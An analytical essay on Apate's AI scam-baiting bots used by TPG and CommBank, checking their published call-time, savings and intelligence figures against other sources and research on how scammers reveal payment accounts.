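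Sources also differ on the length of the longest call. *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers* gives 31 minutes, while GSMA gives 54 minutes for the same trial. Kaafar had already told Australia's Economic Accelerator that the longest conversation "as part of deployment" lasted 54 minutes, without saying which customer's calls it came from. GSMA may have used a call from outside the trial, or the 31-minute figure may come from a smaller batch of TPG's calls.

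### A few long calls among many short ones

A typical call may be shorter or longer than the 72-second average. The invented set of 1,000 calls below has almost that average.

| Length of call | Number of calls | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 800 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 150 | 300 |
| 12 minutes | 40 | 480 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 300 |

The calls total 1,213 minutes, an average of 73 seconds each. But four in five last only ten seconds, while the longest 5% account for almost two-thirds of the time. Recordings of the 50 longest calls would therefore give a much better impression of the system than a random sample, in which most people would quickly hang up.

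The real distribution probably has a similar shape, as it did on the public Lenny server. Some of the calls that TPG diverts must also be silent or recorded. A recording that plays to a bot for 30 seconds adds to the total of "scammers' time", even though no scammer was on the line.

The totals also show that most calls were shorter than the 20 to 27 minutes Kaafar described to Marketplace. In the TPG trial, 155,000 minutes would be enough for at most 7,750 calls of 20 minutes, even if all the other calls took no time, so fewer than 3% of TPG's calls can have lasted that long. The same calculation gives at most 6% with Cointelegraph's 500 days and at most 18% with all of Apate's conversations. Kaafar spoke before the TPG trial began, and may have meant honeypot calls, or only calls in which a scammer had started to talk.

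### What 17 years of scammers' time means

Apate reports that its bots have taken up 17 years of scammers' time over the company's entire history, or about 149,000 hours. This rules out another claim about Apate, that its bots take up "millions of hours" of scammers' time each month. Even two million hours a month would be more than 13 times the reported total.

The 17 years are made up of 24-hour days. A scammer who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 75 years to put in the same time, so in that respect the headline understates the result.

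On average, though, few callers are on the line with a bot at any moment. At TPG, the bots used up 500 days of callers' time, and about 500 days passed between the start of the trial and Cointelegraph's article. If the bots' total covers that whole period, they had an average of one caller on the line, day and night, which is about as many hours as four full-time employees work. If they had instead used up the 500 days within six weeks, the average would have been 12 callers at once.

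TPG therefore accounts for about a quarter of Apate's conversations but only about 8% of their total time. The rest average more than four minutes each. Many of them are probably text chats, and the time a scammer spends on a chat is much harder to measure than the length of a phone call.

A scammer may spend far less time on a chat than it lasts. According to *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, a scammer posing as Elon Musk exchanged 258 messages with a CommBank bot over 48 hours while trying to sell it Tesla shares. If the scammer wrote half of the messages and spent 30 seconds on each, the chat took about an hour of work. Counting the full 48 hours would overstate that by a factor of more than 40, since the scammer could sleep, eat and talk to other people between messages.

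The bank's bots had 2,249 conversations open at once on a Thursday afternoon in April 2026 and were starting about 1,000 a day. When the number of open conversations is steady, it equals the number started each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If that afternoon was typical, the bank's conversations would therefore stay open for a little over two days on average. Apate evidently doesn't count all of this as scammers' time, since even at one day each, 272,000 conversations would come to about 745 years.

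So the 17 years must be based on a narrower measure. Apate may estimate how long a scammer takes to read and type, or it may count only the time spent on phone calls. If it counts only calls, the average of 3 minutes 35 seconds is too low for a call, because it is the time spent on calls divided by a number that also includes chats.

### What an audited count would have to report

An auditor would first have to define what counts as a call. If a caller hangs up during the bot's greeting, the call has been diverted but there has hardly been a conversation. A useful count would separate silent calls and recordings from calls in which a person spoke, and would exclude genuine callers whom the filter diverted by mistake. It would also include the number of different callers, where that can be established, because one call centre ringing a hundred times could otherwise be mistaken for a hundred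 scammers.

Each total would need a start date and an end date, so that readers don't mistake a running total for a monthly rate, and a customer identified by name or at least by number. Calls and chats would need separate totals, with a stated method for converting messages into minutes. Where TPG supplies the phone number and CommBank runs the bot, the auditor would have to assign the conversation to one of them.

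The median call length would be more useful than the average, as would the share of calls that last more than one, five and 20 minutes. Apate must already have most of this data, since its software handles every call from start to finish. The company also keeps other statistics. Kaafar told Marketplace that its dashboard has a milestone for the ten-millionth F-word from a scammer, which would take an average of four per conversation over 2.5 million conversations.

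## Does keeping scammers busy protect real people?

Apate's bots probably protect some people, but far fewer than the published savings suggest. The argument for the bots is that they take up time scammers could otherwise spend on victims. When Commonwealth Bank launched them, its fraud manager James Roberts said that a scammer who is talking to a bot is "not targeting an Australian" during that minute, according to CommBank.

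Keeping scammers busy protects real people only if callers' working time limits the number of thefts. A call centre with more promising leads than staff loses a conversation with a real person whenever one of its callers gets a bot. But if callers spend part of each shift waiting for someone to answer, the bot may just fill idle time. And a gang that is short of mule accounts might not steal much more even if its callers had extra hours.

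Some scams use hardly any human time. A recording that plays to a bot costs the scammer a few cents, and people who scam by chat can hold several conversations at once. A boss whose callers lose hours to bots can also hire more callers, which makes the scam more expensive to run but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of victims.

### Blocking the call would also protect the customer

The argument also holds only if the scammer would otherwise have been talking to a real person. That's doubtful for most diverted calls, because a phone company that can divert a call could usually have blocked it, which keeps the customer just as safe because the phone doesn't ring in either case. Mavenir reported that TPG was already blocking millions of calls before the bots were introduced.

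In TPG's pilot, the filter, rather than the bots, protected anyone the 280,000 calls would otherwise have scammed. The bots only delayed each scammer's next call, by about half a minute on average. Honeypots also only add a delay, because without one the scammer would have reached a dead line and dialled again.

Keeping a scammer busy protects the next person on the scammer's list, who may use another phone company or live in another country. Apate's co-founder Joffe wants to make Australia the hardest place in the world for scammers to target, according to *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers*. If that works, some scammers will give up on Australia and call people elsewhere, so the worldwide gain would be smaller than Australia's.

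Apart from the information it collects, diversion may have one advantage over blocking. GSMA points out that scammers rotate their numbers to get around blacklists. A blocked call can prompt scammers to change numbers, which they have no reason to do if they think they have reached a friendly pensioner. Diversion could therefore keep them on numbers that the filter already recognises, though nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

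### Why people who never pay are expensive

The best theoretical case for fake victims predates Apate. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers who email strangers about a hidden fortune so often name the country best known for that scam, when they could easily lie about their location too. In one collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria.

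Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by the work that replies create. Sending the emails is almost free, but everyone who answers needs a long correspondence, and much of the scammer's work is wasted when someone becomes suspicious just before paying. An absurd story puts those people off at the start. It also puts off some people who would have paid, but the labour it saves is worth more than the money lost.

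The model behind this is short. Let d be the share of the population who would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of them brings a net gain G, and each attempt on anyone else loses C. The scammer can't see who will pay but can guess from clues, and so pursues a fraction t of the payers and a fraction f of the non-payers. The expected profit per person in the population is

d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

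If the scammer pursues everybody, t and f are both 1, and the scam makes money only when d is greater than C/(G + C). Here d is the share of people who would pay, G is what each success brings in, and C is what each failure costs. For example, if 1% of people would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Most scammers do better by being selective. They profit most by starting with the most promising people and stopping when the extra payers no longer cover the cost of the extra non-payers. They reach that point sooner when payers are rare. In one of Herley's examples, where a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of the payers if one person in ten would pay, but only 34% if one in 100 would. The scammer ignores the remaining payers, even though they would have fallen for the scam.

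Bots can act as the fake victims that Herley suggests adding so that payers make up a smaller share of the people who seem worth pursuing. The paper claims that making payers ten times rarer can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

Bots wouldn't achieve that, though, because they lower the proportion of people who would pay without reducing their number. Suppose nine bots joined every real person in the example above, so that payers fell from one in ten to one in 100. Scammers would then pursue 34% of the real payers instead of 82%, which would reduce the number of victims by a factor of 2.4. In Herley's own comparison, the number falls by a factor of almost 24, because the number of people who would pay also falls by a factor of ten.

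Nine bots per person is also far beyond anything Apate has done. TPG diverted about 50,000 calls a month between April and December 2025. If Australians each get six or seven scam calls a month, as Kaafar estimated in 2023, the national total is well over 100 million a month, and the bots would be answering fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

On the other hand, a good bot hurts scammers more than an ordinary person who won't pay. Herley assumes that non-payers generally look less promising than payers, whereas Apate designs its personas to look like ideal victims. In the model, scammers lose the most on targets who seem convinced but never send the money, and a bot that agrees to everything and then stalls by saying it can't find its glasses is this kind of target. This applies only to long calls, because a scammer who hangs up after ten seconds has lost almost nothing.

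Fake victims should also hurt small operations more than large ones. Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. If each success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, the scam is profitable in the long run, but there is a 60% chance that the money runs out before the first success. Bots make the wait between successes longer. A large scam compound, a guarded site where people, often trafficked, work for a criminal gang, can probably survive the longer wait.

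### The savings estimates

Apate and its partners have put a dollar value on the time scammers spend talking to the bots. In June 2025 Kaafar estimated that the bots were preventing more than $1.7 million in losses a month, according to the Australian Department of Education. Two months later GSMA credited the TPG pilot with preventing more than $7.6 million. Both amounts are presumably in Australian dollars. The two estimates largely overlap because both cover about 600 hours of conversation a month.

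| Estimate | Saving | Calls | Hours | Saving per call | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaafar, June 2025 | $1.7 million a month | 300,000 | 600 | $6 | $2,800 |
| GSMA, August 2025 | $7.6 million | 280,000 | 2,400 | $27 | $3,200 |

The savings per call differ by a factor of nearly five, mainly because the table uses Kaafar's figure of 10,000 calls a day. At the 2,300 a day that TPG's pilot averaged, the $1.7 million would come to $24 a call. The savings per hour are similar, which suggests that Apate based both estimates on time.

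Kaafar used an average loss of $2,365 per scam, which he attributed to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service. At that average, $1.7 million is about 720 thefts a month, or one for every 50 minutes of conversation with a bot. GSMA's figure implies one for every 45 minutes. Neither source explains why keeping a scammer busy for that long should prevent one theft.

Another figure in circulation is $13 million. If it covers TPG's nearly 590,000 calls and the 500 days that Cointelegraph reported, it comes to $22 a call and about $1,100 an hour. That would be a third of GSMA's hourly rate, so either Apate changed its method or the $13 million covers a smaller set of calls.

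GSMA says the method for calculating the $7.6 million came from the National Anti-Scam Centre, the government body that runs Scamwatch. But the Centre's report on 2025, *Targeting scams* (2026), explains such a calculation only for scam websites. The Centre estimates that removing more than 7,500 of them avoided $89.4 million in losses, "based on average reported loss per reported URL". That is about $11,900 per website, almost exactly the average loss in 2025 among people who told Scamwatch they had lost money. The Centre therefore seems to assume that each removal prevents one average loss.

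That assumption is crude, but scammers can at least use a website that stays online to rob someone, whereas they can't use a call that the filter has already caught. If Apate followed the same logic, it presumably counted some number of calls or minutes as one prevented theft and multiplied the number of thefts by an average loss.

The estimates also depend heavily on which average loss is used. Scamwatch's 2025 losses average about $1,700 across all reports and $11,900 across those with a loss, while the median loss was $400. Kaafar's figure of $2,365 is near the low end of this range, so it isn't what inflates the estimates.

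The figure of $3,200 an hour implies too many thefts. At that rate, a scammer who worked 1,920 hours a year would steal about $6 million, and about 360 scammers could have stolen all the money Australians reported losing to scams in 2025. Far more scammers than that must target Australia, so an average hour of their time must be worth much less.

Callers' wages also suggest that an hour of scam calling brings in less than A$3,000. At VICE's figure of 20 US cents a minute for a caller, the 2,400 hours in TPG's pilot would have cost the scammers' bosses about US$29,000. An hour of calling must bring in more than it costs, or the business would fail. But if it brought in over A$3,000, bosses would have a strong reason to keep hiring until the easy victims ran out.

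Phone companies also claim large savings from simpler measures. Optus, a rival of TPG, said its Call Stop system had saved customers up to $250 million, according to Cyber Daily's *Optus says its anti-scam measures have saved Australians* (2024). The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Investment scam fusion cell final report* (2024) describes a project that diverted 113 calls to a recorded warning and may have prevented "potentially millions" in losses. If the total were $2 million, that would be almost $18,000 a call, over 600 times GSMA's figure for the bots.

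The difference is plausible because those 113 callers were ringing numbers that scammers had given them, often about fake bonds and term deposits. Many were probably about to send their savings. Stopping a victim at that point is worth much more than delaying a scammer who is working through a list.

### 78 working years

Apate's reported 149,000 hours of scammers' time equal about 78 working years of 1,920 hours each. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office estimated that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. If the bots had taken up all those hours in one year, they would have kept about one in 2,800 of these workers busy full-time.

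This comparison is rough. The UN estimate is three years old and leaves out ordinary call centres in other countries, so the bots probably occupy an even smaller share of the world's scammers. But only some scammers target Australia, and the bots may take up a much larger share of that group's time. Nobody has published a count of how many scammers target Australia.

At VICE's price, 149,000 hours of calling would cost scammers about US$1.8 million. Apate raised more than four times as much in its latest funding round. The bots are therefore not obviously good value as a way of raising scammers' wage bills, and the case for them depends on the thefts they prevent and the information they collect.

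### CommBank's 76% fall

CommBank (2025) reported in August that its customers' scam losses were 76% lower in the first half of 2025 than at their peak in the second half of 2022. This is the most impressive figure associated with Apate. Its bots were running as a pilot at the end of this period, but most of the fall came earlier.

CommBank (2024) reported that losses in the year to June 2024 were half those of the year before, and the bank didn't announce the pilot until that August. Losses in the peak half-year must have been at least the half-year average for that year, so by then losses had already fallen at least 50% from the peak. At most 26 percentage points of the 76-point decline therefore happened while the bots were active.

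The bank had many other measures against scams before and during the pilot. It estimated that NameCheck, which warns customers when a payee's name doesn't seem to fit the account, stopped more than $40 million in scam payments in the year to June 2024. Customers used CallerCheck, which confirms that a caller is from the bank, 3.8 million times that year. The bank had also joined a scheme through which banks, phone companies and technology firms share scam phone numbers and web addresses.

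In November 2024 the bank added warnings that appear just before certain first-time payments (CommBank, 2024). In early 2025 it said it would start asking customers to confirm online banking log-ins in its app. Scam losses were already down more than 70% by then, according to Finextra's *CommBank strengthens online security as customer scam losses drop*. The bank didn't unveil its full fleet of bots until June.

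CommBank spent more than $900 million in the 2025 financial year on protection against fraud, scams, cyber threats and financial crime. The figure has since passed $1 billion a year, according to CommBank's *Australia's ecosystem approach to scams is attracting global attention* (2026). The bots are a small part of that effort, and the bank doesn't credit them with the fall.

Losses are falling at other banks too. ANZ (2026), which isn't one of Apate's named customers, reported a 24% drop in customer scam losses between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. The periods are too different for ANZ to serve as a control group, but its results show that a bank can cut losses without a publicly announced program of scam-baiting bots.

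### Losses across Australia

Australians reported losing $2.18 billion to scams in 2025, the year TPG started diverting calls. This was 7.8% more than in 2024, although still 29.7% below the 2022 peak of $3.1 billion, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. The increase is weak evidence of whether the bots work, because even at the rate GSMA claims for TPG's pilot, they would prevent only about $23 million in losses a year, or 1% of the total.

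Losses fell 25.9% in 2024, and Australia's Economic Accelerator notes that the Centre partly credited disruption work like Apate's for the drop. Apate itself can't have contributed much, because it had only just started its pilot with CommBank.

Any effect of the bots should appear in losses from phone scams. In Scamwatch's data for 2025, losses from scams that began with a phone call fell by 32.4%, while losses from those that began online rose by 21.8%. The fall is consistent with bots making calls less profitable. It is at least as consistent with phone companies blocking 492.7 million scam calls that year, over 1,000 for every call TPG diverted, and with scammers moving to social media of their own accord.

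The decline also started long before the bots. Reports of phone scams to Scamwatch have dropped every year since 2021, and in 2025 they were 73.7% below their 2021 level. To show that the bots sped up the decline, someone would need a comparison with similar calls that the bots didn't answer.

### A trial that would isolate the effect

TPG could make that comparison by taking calls its filter already marks for blocking, blocking some at random and diverting the rest to bots. No customer's phone would ring in either case, so the trial would be unusually easy to justify. Whatever the bots learned would benefit both groups equally, so any difference between them would come from the scammers' lost time.

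TPG would have to randomise scam operations rather than single calls, because a scammer might be blocked at 10:00 and get a bot at 10:01, which would put them in both groups. It would need to sort the calls by operation, using shared numbers, calling patterns and the networks they come from, and then assign each operation to blocking or bots for a week or so. The sorting would miss some operations, but if the mistakes were equally common in both groups, they would mostly make the effect look smaller than it is.

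The main outcome should be how many calls each operation makes to real people in the following hours and days, and how long those people stay on the line. If time with bots displaces time with victims, the operations that get bots should spend less time talking to real customers. If the bots only take up idle time, or the operations add callers to compensate, there should be no difference between the two groups. TPG can see only calls to its own customers, so the trial would be better if other phone companies took part.

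A third group of calls could ring without an answer. Those scammers wouldn't learn that the filter had caught them, but they wouldn't get a conversation. Comparing this group with the bot group would show whether the talking matters or whether most of the benefit comes from hiding the block.

Money lost would be a poor outcome measure for the trial. Australians filed nearly 23,000 reports of scam losses a month in 2025, so even Kaafar's 720 prevented thefts a month would reduce that number by only about 3%. If the real effect is a tenth of that, normal monthly variation would hide it.

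Converting the lost talking time into dollars would take a separate estimate of how much scammers steal per hour of calling. Their records would be the best source. Police have raided call centres in Manila and Bangkok that targeted Australians. After the Manila raid, they identified enough of the targets for the National Anti-Scam Centre to warn more than 5,000 people. If investigators also find shift rosters and payment records in such raids, they could divide the money stolen by the hours worked.

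## What do the bots learn, and who can use it?

The most useful thing a bot can learn is where a scammer wants the money sent. A bank that knows the account can warn any customer who tries to pay into it, even if that customer's scammer never spoke to a bot. Scammers reveal these details in a few percent to about a third of email and chat conversations, depending on the scam. Apate hasn't published a rate for its bots, and its short phone calls probably produce far fewer accounts than its text chats.

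### Why a scammer has to reveal something

A scammer can lie about almost everything, but has to tell the victim where to send the money. 张 points out that scammers have to reveal something when they make other requests too. A scammer who wants someone to log in to a fake bank website has to send the link, and one who wants control of a computer has to connect through a remote-access program such as AnyDesk, which leaves an identifier for the session.

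Сизов notes that banks usually learn these details only after someone has lost money. Joffe told 紫牛新闻 that by the time a bank checks a payment, the scammer has already reached the customer.

In some scams, though, a bot may learn only a phone number, a script and the name of the company the caller claimed to represent. The caller in the MacBook example asked for card details, which a scammer can use without telling the victim where the money will go. A scammer who gets a security code from a victim can log in and make the transfer without the victim's help, and one who asks for gift cards doesn't need a bank account.

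Each kind of detail is useful to different organisations.

| What the scammer reveals | Who can act on it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank that holds it, and other banks | Restrict the account, or warn customers who try to pay it |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Exchanges and blockchain analysis firms | Refuse transfers to it, or trace the money |
| Link to a fake website | Web hosts and phone companies | Take the site down, or block texts that contain the link |
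| Phone number | Phone companies | Block or divert its calls |
| Remote-access session | The program's maker | Shut out the scammer |
| Impersonated organisation | That organisation | Warn its customers |

### From a conversation to a stopped payment

CommBank keeps its procedures private, so the following example is invented. A scammer on WhatsApp offers a persona called Joan a term deposit with an unusually good rate. Joan agrees to put in $5,000 and asks where to send it. The scammer replies with a name, an account number and a BSB, the six-digit code that identifies an Australian bank and branch. Apate's software recognises the numbers, stores them with the conversation and sends CommBank an alert.

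If the account is at CommBank, the bank can check its records. Staff might find that the customer opened it a month ago, that it sat empty for weeks, and that three strangers have since paid in money that left within minutes. If the account is at another bank, CommBank can't see those records or freeze the account, but it can tell the other bank and watch for payments to the account from its own customers.

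That afternoon, a real customer who has been talking to the same gang enters the account as a new payee and tries to send $9,000. CommBank's system finds the match and holds the payment, and the fraud team rings the customer. The call matters as much as the match because, if the bank rejected the payment without convincing the customer that it was a scam, the scammer could supply a different account.

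The bank can also search for customers who have already paid. Some of their money may still be in the account, and a warning could stop them from sending more.

Banks already have other ways to find mule accounts. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports that US banks monitor transactions for signs of money laundering, look for unusual behaviour, and share warnings through FS-ISAC, a financial-industry body. A bot's main advantage is that it can find an account before any stolen money arrives, when there may be no suspicious transactions to notice.

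Such a disclosure can matter more to customers than wasted time because it can protect several people. Suppose Joan's scammer would have used the account for four more payments of $2,000, two of them from CommBank customers, and the bank persuades one of those two customers not to pay. The bank has saved that customer $2,000, even if the gang had callers to spare. But if the gang switches accounts before anyone else pays, the disclosure prevents no losses.

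### What Apate has reported

Apate says its bots have collected more than 250,000 pieces of intelligence, though 紫牛新闻 notes that no independent auditor has fully checked the company's figures. That total averages one piece for every ten conversations, or one for every 36 minutes of scammers' time. A "piece" can be a phone number or the name of an impersonated brand, and one conversation can produce several, so the average is not a 10% disclosure rate. Distinct payment accounts could be a small fraction of the total.

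The TPG pilot identified more than 20,000 impersonated organisations, according to GSMA. Startup Daily attributes the same figure to Kaafar and lists the tax office and MyGov, the Australian government's online services portal, among the organisations. The number is surprisingly large, because if about 45,000 of the pilot's calls were real conversations, as estimated earlier, the bots identified a new organisation in almost half of them. Scammers mostly impersonate a fairly small number of well-known institutions, so the software may have counted "Amazon", "Amazon security" and a misheard version of either as three organisations. The count may also include small companies whose own telemarketers were calling.

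The claim about 22 disrupted scam operations is harder to assess. 紫牛新闻 credits bots that placed calls for an unnamed Australian bank, while 杨 writes that the bank used Apate's data to foil the scams. Neither explains how long the disruption lasted or what counts as an operation, which could be anything from one fake website to a call centre.

Apate also says it supplies scammers' cryptocurrency wallet addresses to a blockchain analysis firm. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency usually buys it from an exchange first, so the bank sees only the payment to the exchange, not the scammer's wallet. But most blockchains are public, so an analyst who knows one wallet can follow the money to others, and sometimes to an exchange that knows the owner's name.

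In July 2026, Apate reported finding brokers who were looking for Indian bank accounts. If scammers need brokers to find accounts, accounts are probably harder for them to replace than phone numbers, so a bank that shuts one down would do them more damage than blocking a number would.

Customers have confirmed that they use the intelligence but have not confirmed how much it achieves. According to Finextra's *CommBank deploys batallion of AI powered bot profiles to chat with scammers*, the information goes directly into CommBank's scam controls and to other organisations that fight scams in Australia. In Startup Daily's *A smack in the bots* (2025), Roberts, the bank's fraud manager, said it helps identify emerging threats. CommBank's *The latest scam tactics to watch out for* (2025) also describes the bots mainly as a source of insight into scammers' tactics.

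Knowing the tactics is useful even when a bot gets no account number. If hundreds of callers start using a new story about unpaid road tolls, CommBank can warn customers that week. But the bank hasn't published the number of mule accounts it found through Apate or the payments it stopped because of them. Yang attributes the bank's 76% fall in scam losses to the intelligence, although most of it came before the bots.

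According to MSSP Alert, the Mobileum partnership would send phone companies' fraud teams details of mule accounts, wallets and impersonated brands. A phone company can't stop a bank transfer, so the account details would be of little use unless it passed them on to banks. It can make more direct use of phone numbers and links.

### 466 accounts by email

The best published evidence on disclosure comes from an email system studied by Siadati and colleagues. Its operator collected 2,638 addresses that had sent scam emails, and the system wrote to each one as one of ten invented people. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a human reviewer checked every message before it went out. Reviewers sent the drafts unedited for the first 120 days and could change them for the remaining 34. The system and the scammers exchanged 18,797 messages.

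The scammer revealed a mule account in 466 conversations, or 18% of the total. More than a thousand of the others never started because the scammer didn't answer the first message, and about half of the unresponsive addresses had already stopped working.

The study reports a disclosure rate of about 32% among scammers who replied. This fits its figure of 1,170 addresses that never answered, which leaves 1,468 that did. Elsewhere the study gives the number who replied as 1,285, which would raise the rate to 36%, and one passage counts only 33 successful conversations. The 18% figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on how many scammers replied.

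Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days, and about a fifth within 24 hours. The typical scammer gave up the account after eight messages, partly because the system was direct and repeatedly used phrases such as "let me know where to send the money". The system sent about 20 messages for every conversation that produced an account. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each message, each disclosure would take ten minutes of human work, which seems a small amount for information that could stop a theft.

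Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence helps, because successful conversations averaged 23 messages and unsuccessful ones seven. However, scammers disclosed an account after about ten messages on average, so much of the extra length came afterwards. A scammer who expects a payment has good reason to keep writing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a bot could get more accounts by prolonging unproductive conversations.

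The evidence that human editing speeds up disclosure is also weak. Disclosures took 3.8 days on average with editing and 8.9 days without it. But the edited phase lasted only 34 days, so it couldn't include the very slow disclosures that raised the average without editing, one of which took more than 120 days. The median with editing was 3.2 days, almost the same as the overall median.

A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't report whether the accounts were real or how many were duplicates. The operator shared its findings with financial institutions, but the study doesn't report what happened next, including whether any bank closed the accounts. Siadati works at a private company, Cybera, and the researchers obtained the messages under a confidentiality agreement, which makes the count hard for outsiders to check.

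### Slower scams, fewer accounts

Scammers who spend weeks building trust reveal much less. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a University of California, San Diego system for studying "pig butchering", a scam in which a stranger befriends or courts the victim and only later brings up an investment. The researchers created 37 personas with jobs, families, hobbies and AI-generated selfies, gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, and waited for scammers to write to them.

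Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and CHATTERBOX talked to 568 of them. If a scammer wanted to move to a private messaging app, the system could continue the conversation on WhatsApp. A person approved the start of each conversation and checked the system's early replies and sensitive steps such as sending a selfie.

CHATTERBOX can get more than one payment account out of the same scammer by using a persona who is eager to invest but bad with technology. When the scammer suggests a way to pay, the persona asks for the exact details, then reports that it didn't work, perhaps because of a forgotten password or a full phone. This gives the scammer a reason to suggest another way to pay. The persona refuses gift cards, which are harder to trace than bank or cryptocurrency transfers.

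Even so, only 2.9% of conversations produced a cryptocurrency address and 3.7% an account on the payment service CashApp. These figures exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, so the rates across all conversations were probably lower. Both details typically appeared after 70 or more messages, but about half of the conversations ended before 30. In conversations that moved to WhatsApp, both rates were 7.7%, though this may be because the scammers who moved were more serious.

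Links were more common, at 9.4% of conversations, which makes sense because pig-butchering victims often "invest" through a fake trading website or app. In one conversation from a pilot version, the scammer spent days chatting about meals and music before pushing the persona to install such an app. CHATTERBOX never installed it, so the conversation couldn't show where the money would have gone. Seven weeks is also short for a scam that can last months.

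Running the language model cost about US$2 a day at peak use, so this kind of baiting could still be economic with low disclosure rates. Paying the people who reviewed the conversations would cost much more. CHATTERBOX was a research tool, not a service for banks. The researchers removed scammers' phone numbers and account names from the transcripts and did not try to identify anyone.

The two studies suggest that the disclosure rate depends heavily on the type of scam. An email scammer whose correspondent offers to pay has little reason to wait, while a romance scammer who names an account in the first week could ruin the scheme. A single rate for all of Apate's bots would therefore be of little use unless the company also reported rates by scam type.

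Neither study covers phone calls. *Beyond the Prank* (Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that technical support scammers took about 17 minutes to reach the payment stage. At most about 3% of the calls in TPG's pilot can have lasted that long. Some scammers ask for money sooner, but most of the diverted calls must have been too short to reveal an account. A one-minute call can still reveal which brand the scammer is impersonating and how the script begins.

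### What human baiters count as success

Experienced human baiters also aim to do more than waste scammers' time. Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed 17 people who bait technical support scammers, who claim to have found a virus on the victim's computer. Most wanted to keep scammers away from real victims, and most also collected evidence to report. One said the "ultimate" successful call produces an account number, the bank's name, and the account holder's name and address. Others collected cryptocurrency wallets and AnyDesk identifiers, and one had recently obtained about 73 bank accounts from a single scammer.

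A few were stricter and wanted to see the account closed, the phone number shut down or the police take action. The 250,000 pieces of intelligence that Apate's bots collected would not meet that standard, because the figure doesn't show what anyone did with them.

The baiters build fake online banks with transaction histories to get past the payment stage, and some play traffic noise so the scammer believes they are driving to buy gift cards. About half said they end the call without revealing the trick once they have what they want. This is good practice for a bot too, since a scammer who discovers the trick can abandon the account before a bank acts.

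Getting someone to use the information is often harder than collecting it. One baiter rang a bank with details of a scammer's account and was told, "I don't know what to do with this." Another sends accounts to contacts in banks' anti-money-laundering teams. The baiters considered banks the quickest to act, while police action requiring warrants or subpoenas could take weeks or months. Apate's direct connection to CommBank may therefore be as valuable as its bots, because the information reaches people who expect it and know how to use it.

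Companies outside banking can also help. After scammers misused the remote-access program ScreenConnect, its maker removed features that had let them hide the program from users and add real businesses' logos to it.

In these interviews, a small group of volunteers describe their own work, and many of them belong to overlapping online communities. But the researchers screened them carefully from a pool of 146 applicants. They also deliberately interviewed two applicants who had failed the screening, and both turned out to be faking their experience.

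### How quickly the information goes stale

Scammers' phone numbers often last less than a day, according to one of the baiters. Mule accounts probably last longer, since somebody has to open, buy or hijack each one, but a gang with a good supply could replace them within hours. Siadati and colleagues didn't measure how long the accounts stayed in use.

The table shows why this matters. The first column gives the time it takes scammers to abandon half of the accounts they are using now, assuming they abandon accounts at a steady rate. These times are invented.

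| Half of accounts abandoned after | Still in use 1 hour after disclosure | After 1 day | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 89% | 6% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 97% | 50% | 13% |
| 1 week | Almost all | 91% | 74% |

A daily list from Apate would be nearly as good as a live feed if accounts last a week, but if they last six hours, most of the list would be useless by the time the bank received it. The relevant delay starts when the scammer reveals the account. The three days that the email conversations took to reach that point don't matter much, because a scammer who expects money immediately will presumably give an account that works at the time.

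A bank can still use an abandoned account to find earlier victims or other accounts that received the same money. Cryptocurrency is a bigger problem for banks. One baiter told Alsyefi and colleagues that scammers were moving from money mules to cryptocurrency, which would gradually make lists of bank accounts less useful.

### When the account belongs to the wrong person

A bank shouldn't freeze an account just because a scammer mentioned it to a bot. The simplest mistake is a wrong digit, a real danger on a poor phone line. A Bitcoin address has a built-in check that catches nearly all typing errors, but a misheard bank account number may belong to someone else. The bot can reduce this risk by reading the number back, as a nervous victim naturally might.

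Scammers can plant false details too. A scammer who suspects a bot could give it a rival gang's account, which might help the bank, or the account of an innocent business that prints its bank details on its invoices. If banks froze accounts automatically, a scammer could use the bots to freeze the account of almost anyone whose account number they knew. Scammers may also learn to screen out bots before revealing a genuine account.

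Other accounts do receive stolen money, but their owners don't know it. Some people answer advertisements for jobs "processing payments", and others forward money for someone they met online and believe they love. A scammer may have hijacked the account of a person who rarely checks it. The bank is right to stop the money in these cases, but treating the owner as a criminal would harm another victim.

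Checking the bot's information against the bank's own records would prevent many mistakes. Suppose scammers reveal 1,000 accounts, of which 950 are mule accounts and 50 belong to people with no connection to the scam. Freezing them all would harm those 50 people. Now suppose the bank also checks for suspicious activity, which flags 80% of mule accounts and 2% of ordinary ones. If the bank freezes only the accounts this check flags, it freezes 760 mule accounts and about one innocent person's account.

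The drawback is that 190 mule accounts stay open, probably including many new ones that haven't received any money yet. The bank can still hold a customer's payment to one of these accounts for an hour and ask a few questions, which does little harm if the information is wrong. Freezing somebody's account can leave them unable to pay rent or buy food, so it should require much stronger evidence.

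Repeated disclosures of the same account are good evidence only if they come from separate scam operations, because one scammer could give an innocent person's account to 20 bots. The bank should also check whether the name the scammer gave matches the account holder's, although a match isn't proof, because a scammer planting an innocent person's account could also give the right name.

Alsyefi and colleagues recommend that researchers validate public scam data before using it, and that people rather than software verify scammers' phone numbers, since mistakes could harm uninvolved people. The same caution makes sense for bank accounts, where a mistake can do more damage. CommBank (2026) has built an AI agent that spots new fraud and helps create defences against it, and says people remain accountable for the outcomes of its AI models. It isn't clear whether the agent uses Apate's intelligence.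 If it does, a false detail from one conversation could become a rule that affects many customers, so somebody should check the evidence before the rule takes effect.

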